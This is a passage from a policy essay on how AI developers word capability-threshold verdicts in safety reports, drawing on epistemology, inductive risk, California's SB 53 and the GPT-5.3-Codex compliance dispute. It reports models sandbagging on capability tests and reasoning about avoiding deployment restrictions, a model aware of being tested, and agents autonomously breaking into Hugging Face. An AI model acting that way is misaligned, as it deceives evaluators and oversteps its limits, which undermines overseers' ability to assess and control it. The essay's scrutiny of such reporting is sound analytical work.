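The opposite problem arises when L is enormous. If missing a crossing would be a million times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the rule triggers when the probability of a crossing is about one in a million. No developer can show that the probability is lower than that, so it would have to treat every new model as having crossed. But developers usually have options between full safeguards and none. A developer can restrict a few customers for a month while it runs more tests, which makes K much smaller, and reserve the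 most burdensome measures for higher probabilities.

### What changed between August and September

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity became more definite over four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's wording | What the words describe |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | The evidence |
| 18 August | "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold | The evidence |
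| 1 September | "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold | OpenAI's belief and, by implication, the model |
| 3 September | "meets our Critical threshold" | The model |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. As one precaution, OpenAI began monitoring Astra's written reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called the August statement a "designation", which a reader could easily take to mean that OpenAI had classified it that way. The wording of 18 August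 comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI gave the same two conditions for the Critical threshold on 7 August and 1 September, and attributed its new view to more evidence and additional evaluations. If that is the whole explanation, Astra already met the threshold on 7 August. Anyone who said so that day would have been right, but would have lacked the evidence OpenAI gathered later.

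But the model may have changed too. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, though that probably affects what the model attempts more than what it can do. If Astra crossed the threshold during August, "Astra does not meet Critical" was true on 7 August and false by 1 September. Running the September tests on the version from early August would show which happened, but OpenAI did not mention doing this in its announcement. Given how short the interval was and how well Astra was already performing, the extra evidence seems the more likely explanation.

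Whether Astra had already crossed the threshold in July matters because the framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. If it had, part of its development took place before OpenAI tightened its controls. A precautionary designation protects people only once someone suspects a problem, so developers need to test often during training.

Google used the same phrase in October for Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model. In the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Mowshowitz reproduces, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including those for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, help with biological threats, and a model's potential to undermine or evade human oversight.

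"Approaching" makes this much weaker than OpenAI's August statement about Astra. A model can approach a threshold while remaining well below it, and Google's summary doesn't define how near is near enough, so a reader learns little about the model's level. The sentence would be false only if Google had evidence that Argon without its mitigations was not close to the threshold. Google added new mitigations, which suggests it took the possibility seriously. Mowshowitz notes that developers increasingly run a range of tests and then form an overall judgement. He thinks this works if they have a strong safety culture and follow the spirit of their rules, and fails completely if the people in charge want only the appearance of safety.

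### Who knows that the car is safe

A developer may go further and say "We know it is safe." Whether this is true depends on the evidence as well as on the model. Epistemic contextualists hold that it also depends on the speaker's context.

In Chen's example, a man called John reads expert reviews, takes test drives and looks up crash-test results before buying a car. He chooses a clunky but reliable model and tells his friends that at least he knows it is safe. Jeanine, an engineer who designed one component of the car's safety system, says John doesn't know this because he doesn't understand how the system works. She adds that she doesn't know it either, because she can't be sure how her component fits with the rest.

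Chen proposes that knowing something means eliminating the relevant alternatives, the possibilities that would make it false and that the context doesn't allow people to ignore. John has to eliminate the possibility that the car did badly in crash tests, and he has done so. Jeanine's job is to think about rarer failures, so many more possibilities are relevant by her standard, and neither of them has eliminated them all. John's "I know the car is safe" and Jeanine's "John does not know the car is safe" can then both be true. Chen rejects the explanation that John is fairly sure and Jeanine wants to be surer, because someone who is only "pretty sure" that the car is in the garage doesn't seem to know that it is.

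John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defend a rival view, on which the standard for knowing something depends on the circumstances of the person said to know it, whoever is speaking. Chen objects that John would then know the car was safe while Jeanine, who helped to design it, would not. Defenders could answer that Stanley ties the standard to what a person stands to lose. John will be driving the car, so he has at least as much at stake as Jeanine, and it isn't obvious that his standard should be lower.

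The problem of lost disagreement arises here too, because John and Jeanine seem to be talking past each other. Chen replies that Jeanine is making two claims: that John doesn't meet the higher standard, and that the higher standard is the better one to use. People often accept the second kind of claim about safety, because lives may depend on it. But Chen notes that a lower standard can be more practical when the small reduction in risk isn't worth what it takes to be more certain, which is the same trade-off as between K and L.

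Context affects whether "We know the model is safe" is true by setting both how much risk "safe" allows and which possibilities the evidence has to exclude. A customer who wants help with letters may need to exclude invented facts and leaked data. A biosecurity evaluator also has to consider whether someone could remove the safeguards, or whether the model did badly on purpose because it recognised a test. Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence about how much this affects the results. An evaluator therefore can't ignore the possibility of deliberate underperformance, even if the customer can.

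Even by a low standard for "know", nobody can know something false. If the car's brakes are defective, John didn't know that it was safe, however many reviews he read. Likewise, a developer that says "We know it is safe" is wrong if the model is unsafe, even if its testing was exemplary.

Chen thinks regulation can help by getting companies and regulators to agree on which failures they must exclude. Regulation also helps John, because a car that has passed federal tests is free of many faults he could not have checked for himself. She warns that if the rules are less thorough than buyers suppose, buyers will be overconfident. The danger is greater when a company writes the rules for its own product, as AI developers have with their safety frameworks.

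### Whether stakes should change what is asserted

The decision rule lets stakes affect what a developer does. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that stakes also affect which claims a scientist should accept. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

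On Rudner's view, a company needs stronger evidence for "does not reach the threshold" when the threshold concerns pandemics than when it concerns spam. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The same batch of vaccine might go to a doctor treating children or a vet treating monkeys, and no single verdict of "safe" suits both. Published threshold claims have the same problem, since a school and a bank may face very different losses. A developer that followed Jeffrey would publish the 22% from the earlier example and let the school and the bank each apply their own K and L.

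Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 22% has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports that number. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 22% confident of something differs from accepting a claim about one's confidence.

Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at earlier steps in research. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists examined slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting a doubtful slide as cancer risks needless regulation, while counting it as healthy risks missing a danger. These choices affect the data used to calculate any probability, so a scientist can't avoid them by reporting only the probability.

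OpenAI makes similar choices in its tests. It counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, so that they don't hide what the model can do. It counts a simulated network as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. A model with a one in ten chance of success on each attempt would pass about four times in five. Both choices make OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous ability and more likely to overestimate one. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch misuse, but anyone who wants a neutral estimate has to adjust for them.

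There is still a strong objection to letting stakes decide what a developer asserts. Under the 5% rule, a developer should treat a model as High when there is a 6% chance that it is. If the developer also announced that the model was High, the announcement would very probably be false, and readers would learn how cautious the developer was but little about the model. The problem arises partly because "accept" can mean either asserting something or acting as if it were true. A driver who fastens a seat belt prepares for a crash without asserting that there will be one.

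People may become less careful when they read that a model "does not reach" a threshold, so when the stakes are high, it makes sense to require that the probability of a crossing be very low before anyone says this. High stakes don't similarly justify saying "meets" on weak evidence, because the developer can add the safeguards without saying it. For probabilities in between, OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.3-Codex is a good solution because it let the company take precautions against the danger without claiming to have established it.

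Douglas also holds, in her later work, that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but can't themselves be reasons to believe something. A company that would lose a billion dollars by delaying a launch therefore can't count that loss as evidence that its model is below the threshold. It could still argue that, because the loss would be so large, it needs overwhelming evidence before it says "meets", and meanwhile publish "does not reach" after a few failed attempts. Douglas's restriction alone doesn't rule this out, because both decisions concern how much evidence is enough. The objection is that the company has given full weight to its own losses and almost none to other people's.

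## Choosing a truth standard for evaluation reports and writing to it

A company could require overwhelming proof before it writes that a system "meets" a threshold, but very little before it writes that a system "does not reach" one, and go for years without publishing a false sentence. To explain what is wrong with that, a reader needs a truth standard, a test that a published statement must pass to be acceptable. There are at least five to choose from: the statement must be literally true by the framework's published wording, good enough for a declared purpose, backed by adequate evidence, not misleading to its likely readers, or supported by a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specified use.

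### Four statements and five standards

Imagine that a developer publishes four statements about a model called N.

- The lucky verdict is "N does not reach the High threshold for biology". It is true, but the developer made only three careless attempts at each test.
- The unlucky verdict uses the same words about a later version of N. The developer tested that version for months with the best methods anyone knew. A year later, an outsider finds a way of prompting it that takes it over the threshold, so the verdict was false all along.
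- The empty finding is "We found no dangerous biological capability in N". The developer ran no biology tests.
- The stray claim is "N is safe". The developer was thinking of a trial with 300 trained researchers, but it put the sentence on its public home page without explanation.

| | Literal wording | Declared purpose | Adequate evidence | Likely readers | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
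| Lucky verdict | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails if the report omits the number of attempts | Fails |
| Unlucky verdict | Fails | Sound method, wrong result | Passes on most accounts | Fails unless it mentions the limits of the tests | Passes until the discovery |
| Empty finding | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Stray claim | No verdict, if the framework doesn't define "safe" | Fails, because nobody declared a purpose | Passes for what the developer meant | Fails | Fails, because it names no use |

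Critics of AI companies often favour the literal wording of a threshold, because it holds a company to words it chose. The wording can also settle questions that a paraphrase leaves open. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in self-improvement if its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. If that wording still applied in November 2026, "GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold" was a claim about the model's effect on OpenAI's whole research staff. Success rates on research tasks are relevant to that claim, but someone still has to estimate how much those successes help researchers.

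This standard is only as strict as the text. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analyse which actions the document allows, demands or discourages, and reach the conclusion stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. One gap is that OpenAI's leadership can reject the safeguards its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, so a release that went against the group's advice might still comply with the text.

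The idea of judging a statement by its purpose comes from Wendy Parker, a philosopher who works on climate science. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she argues that scientists should ask whether a model, such as a climate simulation, is adequate for a particular purpose, not just how accurately it represents the world. The answer depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the model. She also distinguishes adequacy on one occasion from adequacy for a type of use, where success is very likely but not certain. The developer's testing before the unlucky verdict was adequate for its type of use but not on that occasion.

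Parker's view extends fairly naturally to safety reports, although she was not writing about them or proposing a theory of truth. A score from a product's default settings may be adequate for telling customers what to expect but useless for deciding whether to leave out safeguards. The standard forbids using the score for a purpose it can't serve, while allowing simplifications that are strictly false but harmless for the purpose. It depends on the developer declaring the purpose honestly.

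Philosophers disagree about how much evidence an assertion needs. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. This rule forbids even a reasonable verdict if it turns out to be false. Jennifer Lackey proposed in 2007 that a claim need only be reasonable for the speaker to believe, which would allow such a verdict. Evaluators tend to take Lackey's view. METR, for instance, criticised the evidence in Anthropic's risk report while agreeing with its conclusion.

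OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows how this standard works in practice. It says that OpenAI's tests "indicate we can rule out High" for self-improvement. The card lists two tests, one on changes to a large code repository and one on 20 research problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day. On both, the model scored about the same as its predecessor or slightly lower. But the card also includes a report from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose when answering questions about its capabilities in subjects such as biology, and that in some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This doesn't show that the model held back on the self-improvement tests, and "does not reach" may well have been true. But "rule out" is a strong claim to base on two tests of a model reported to sometimes underperform on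 purpose.

A standard based only on evidence allows the empty finding, because the developer has excellent evidence that it found nothing. The problem is what readers will infer. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading people with a true sentence is not in general better than lying to them.

American securities lawyers work with a version of this standard. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company's sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves mistaken. But the opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court's example was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that writes "We believe N is below High" without having run the tests is in the same position.

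Deciding which readers count is difficult. A report that protected every possible reader from every possible mistake would be unreadable. Courts usually ask how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, and that reader resembles King's attentive hearer. The likely readers of a system card include journalists who will quote one line, so a developer can't claim that such quotation was unexpected.

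A more demanding standard is the safety case, which operators write in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil. The British Ministry of Defence describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The top-level claim might be "N is acceptably safe for use by verified security teams". Beneath it are narrower claims, such as "the filters stop requests for working malware", each with its own evidence. Under this standard, a claim must state the intended use, and readers can see which steps they would have to challenge.

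A safety case can still miss a fatal hazard. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and missed the hazard. A company that has already chosen a launch date is under similar pressure to assume its system is safe, so its safety case needs a reviewer who looks for flaws in it.

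### What the law requires

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has prohibited frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, from making such a statement about their compliance with their own frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

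The rule combines three of the standards. "False" concerns what the statement asserts, "misleading" concerns its effect on readers, and the exemption concerns the speaker's honesty and evidence. Because the exemption requires both good faith and reasonableness, a sincere but careless developer can't use it. The unlucky verdict would probably be exempt, but the empty finding would not, since a developer that ran no tests could hardly claim good faith. The lucky verdict isn't false, but it could mislead readers about how much testing supported it. The legislature did not define "materially", so courts will have to decide how much an error must matter.

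Definitions can also make a true statement misleading. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer using the framework's definition could truthfully report no meaningful risk of severe harm from a model that might help someone kill 200 people, which would badly mislead a reader who had the statute in mind.

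OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts figures close to the statute's. OpenAI designates this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. The document's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, but it numbers its tiers instead of calling them "High" and "Critical". A report that says "We complied with our framework" therefore needs to name the framework.

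A rule against misleading statements may seem to reward companies that say less. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. Under a similar rule, an AI developer with cautious lawyers might replace "N does not reach High" with "We take safety seriously".

SB 53 doesn't let large developers stay completely silent. When one releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It must also send summaries of risks from its internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency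 Services, normally every three months. The exemption also reduces the incentive to stay silent, because a developer that tests carefully and turns out to be wrong has little to fear.

This reply answers the worry that developers will say nothing, but it is less effective against the worry that they will be vague. The developer must summarise its results, but it doesn't have to publish how many attempts it made or how hard it tried to elicit the model's abilities. It also doesn't have to give a verdict specific enough to turn out false. The ban on misleading statements should catch a summary that reports only the flattering results, but probably not one that reports all of them vaguely.

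Other jurisdictions set different standards. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 forbade large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required. A merely careless developer would not have violated that rule, whereas in California carelessness defeats the exemption. Legislators have since amended the act, so a developer would need to check the final text before relying on this contrast.

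The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to asking for a safety case. Signatories with the most advanced models must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable. OpenAI commits in its governance framework to documenting such a justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Any safety claim would benefit from listing such conditions, because readers would then know when to stop relying on it. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to fine a company that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a company can be fined for some omissions as well as for false statements.

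Older laws against deceiving the public apply as well. The day before OpenAI released GPT-6.2, the California Attorney General's office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that it had sued the company for having "misled and endangered the public". The suit mainly concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's claims include public nuisance and "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI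 has published since July.

Under California's unfair competition law, a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even without proof that the company meant to. If the court reaches that question, it will have to decide how ordinary people understood OpenAI's promises, and it can't determine that by reading the framework literally.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about the meaning of a sentence in a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported both the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance".

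The argument turns on a table in the Preparedness Framework. For models that are High in cybersecurity, one column describes the risks. It explains that such a model could defeat OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The next column lists safeguards. It requires protections against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". That column doesn't mention autonomy. The Midas Project's claim, that OpenAI appeared to have released a High model without these protections, therefore has two possible truth conditions:

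| Reading | OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards if |
|---|---|
| The Midas Project's | The model was High in cybersecurity and in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI's | Both of those held and the model also had long-range autonomy |

OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest the Midas Project's reading. It said it had intended the other reading and would make this explicit in later versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

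Both readings have some support. The heading of the safeguards column calls them "risk-specific", which suggests that they apply only where the risk in the neighbouring column does. But some entries carry conditions such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added one about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which an outside reader with no stake in the dispute posted on LessWrong before it began, leaned towards the Midas Project's reading that High cybersecurity "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards.

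Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, because that party could have made it clear. Nobody has established that this rule applies to safety frameworks, but the reason for it does. Only OpenAI could have clarified its framework's wording earlier, and the Midas Project argued that it should have done so before the release. OpenAI instead published its interpretation along with the model whose compliance depended on it.

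OpenAI's reading also depends on whether the model has long-range autonomy. A company spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust test for it. The card's other evidence is mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, a security company, ran it on, which supports OpenAI's judgement. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that results on its simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

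OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because that had not been shown. If it had applied its cautious rule to both abilities, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading, assuming large-scale internal use. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for the safeguards report that a High model with long-range autonomy would need.

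"OpenAI complied with its framework" is therefore false on the Midas Project's reading if internal use was large-scale, and poorly supported on OpenAI's reading. Whether it is simply false depends on whether the framework's text determines which reading is correct, and a supervaluationist could reasonably say that it doesn't. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. It is also unclear which of OpenAI's two documents was its legal framework in February, because the governance framework has no date. That may matter less than it seems, since the rule about misleading statements covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it follows.

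The argument from missing autonomy was harder to make after July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*, noted that the models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. He thought "a plain reading" put the models at the Critical level, where the framework told OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But even Johnston, who wanted to hold OpenAI to its literal words, accepted that they didn't quite settle the case. The phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the attack might not have included the most severe kind of flaw.

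### Following the rules and giving a fair picture

Accountants long ago separated the question of whether accounts follow the rules from the question of whether they give a fair picture. In a standard American audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" its finances, in conformity with the accounting rules. International auditing standards distinguish rulebooks that require only compliance from those that also require fair presentation. Under a fair-presentation rulebook, managers may have to disclose more than the specific rules require and, in very rare cases, depart from a rule that would give a false picture.

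An American case shows why the difference matters. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), prosecutors charged three accountants over the books of Continental Vending, which had lent money to an affiliate. The notes to the accounts didn't disclose that the affiliate had passed the money to Continental's president. Eight expert witnesses testified that accounting rules didn't require this disclosure, but the appeals court upheld the convictions because following the rules did not settle whether the accounts as a whole gave a fair picture.

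With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI does better on fair presentation than on following its framework. The card disclosed the ambiguity, the lack of a robust test for autonomy and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring. Anyone who read all of it would have had a reasonably accurate idea of the situation, even if the release broke the framework. Conversely, a developer could follow every line of a weak framework and still publish a card that gave readers a false sense of security.

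The comparison has limits. Companies don't write the accounting rules that apply to them, and the auditor is a separate firm. Accounts also measure most things in money, which is easier to add up than danger. But when auditors can't get enough evidence, they publish a disclaimer stating that they have formed no opinion, and evaluators could do the same. "We have not determined whether N reaches High" is an acceptable statement and should not count as a failure to report.

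### Writing the sentence

A report can combine several standards. The verdict should be literally true under a named version of the framework, and the accompanying evidence should be strong enough to support it. The page as a whole should not mislead foreseeable readers. A developer needs a safety case only if it wants to use the word "safe." A writer who finds this too demanding can leave out the verdict and report the results.

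Take an invented framework in which a model is High in cybersecurity if it can solve at least 75% of 40 simulated attacks, which is 30 of them. The framework doesn't specify a setup. The developer's own setup gets N to solve 26 (65%). An outside evaluator uses a setup that gives the model a larger budget and better notes, and N solves 31 (77.5%). Both make one attempt at each task. The developer then publishes this:

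"N does not reach the High threshold for cybersecurity and is safe to release."

Read literally, the first half of the sentence is false if the best known setup counts and true if only the developer's setup counts. The sentence doesn't specify which setup counts or declare a purpose that would settle it, so the developer isn't entitled to a flat "does not reach". The 65% figure is better for describing how N performs in the developer's product, but 77.5% is better for deciding whether N needs safeguards against attackers, who could copy the evaluator's setup.

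Whether the developer had enough evidence depends partly on the date. Before the evaluator reported, the developer had only one run, in which the model solved 26 of the 40 tasks. If those tasks stand for a wider class of attacks, a model that solves exactly 75% of that class would still solve 26 or fewer about one time in ten. That is weak support for "does not reach", and after the evaluator's result there is almost no support for it.

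The likely reader is worst served, because they will assume that nobody had taken N over the threshold when the developer knows that somebody had. Under SB 53, a court would probably find the sentence misleading and would be unlikely to accept that it was made in good faith, though a developer that published before it knew of the outside result would have a better defence. The sentence also fails as a safety case, because "safe to release" doesn't say to whom or with what protections, and the evidence contradicts the premise the claim seems to rest on.

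The repair is to fill in seven details:

| Detail | For N |
|---|---|
| Threshold version | High for cybersecurity, version 2.1 of the framework |
| Model version | The checkpoint of 3 June, with refusals and filters switched off |
| Use | Release to verified security teams |
| Elicitation | Two setups, with up to 2 million tokens per task (the developer's) and 10 million (the evaluator's) |
| Success rate | 26 and 31 tasks out of 40, one attempt each, against a mark of 30 |
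| Confidence | A repeat of the better run could fall below the mark |
| Audience | Security teams, regulators and journalists |

The entry for confidence is a rough calculation. If N had a 77.5% chance of solving each task, a second run with the evaluator's setup would fall short of 30 slightly more than a quarter of the time. If N always solves some tasks and never solves others, as METR found for many of GPT-5's tasks, a second run would be much more like the first. Several attempts at each task would show which case is closer to the truth.

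The developer can then write:

"The 3 June checkpoint of N, tested without its safeguards, meets the High threshold for cybersecurity in version 2.1 of our framework, which requires solving 30 of 40 tasks. The framework does not specify a test setup. We count the result from the best setup we know of, because an attacker could use it too. That setup, from an outside evaluator, solved 31 tasks with up to 10 million tokens per task. Ours solved 26 with up to 2 million. The higher result is only one task above the threshold, so a repeat test could fall below it. We are releasing N to verified security teams with our High safeguards on. We have not assessed whether it is safe for general release."

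A reader who thinks only the developer's setup should count can see that the verdict would change, and can argue about that choice without accusing anyone of hiding a result. If the developer doubts the outside result, perhaps because some of the evaluator's runs look like cheating, it can write that it has not determined whether N meets the threshold and is treating N as High while it checks.

This is far too long for a launch post, and the details belong in the card, but the short version should still make the same claim. "An outside test put N just above our High mark for cyberattack skills, and our own test put it below. We are applying our High safeguards" is 26 words, and a journalist could quote either sentence alone without giving a false impression of the verdict. Mowshowitz remarks that much of a system card has to be there in case something goes wrong. That material protects the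 developer but doesn't inform someone who reads only the summary.

### Signs that a report has gone wrong

Someone checking a report can look for these problems before studying any of the test results.

- The word "safe" appears without a use, or with a use in one place and none in the summary.
- A paraphrase has replaced the threshold. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI described High self-improvement as equivalence to "a performant mid-career research engineer". The framework's version is about the effect of giving such an assistant to every researcher.
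- The threshold has changed since the last report and the new one doesn't mention it. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A report that gives no version number leaves readers to discover the change for themselves.
- A company announces how it interprets a rule at the same time as the release that depends on the interpretation.
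- A level of capability has turned into a level of risk. OpenAI wrote of both "High capability" and "High risk" in biology in the same card, but the thresholds measure what a model can do, and the risk also depends on the safeguards.
- "Did not demonstrate" has become "lacks". OpenAI's spokesperson used the first phrase about long-range autonomy, and Nolan's article gives the company's belief as the second.
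- A negative verdict comes without the number of attempts, the budget or the setup. Under its governance framework, OpenAI treats a one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score from one attempt can't support "does not reach" by itself.
- An outside evaluator took part, but its results are missing or appear only where they agree with the developer's.
- "Treated as" has become "is", as in Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex. This can also happen inside a single sentence. OpenAI wrote in the card that it was "treating" the model as High in biology, and applying the same safeguards as for other models that "reach this designation".
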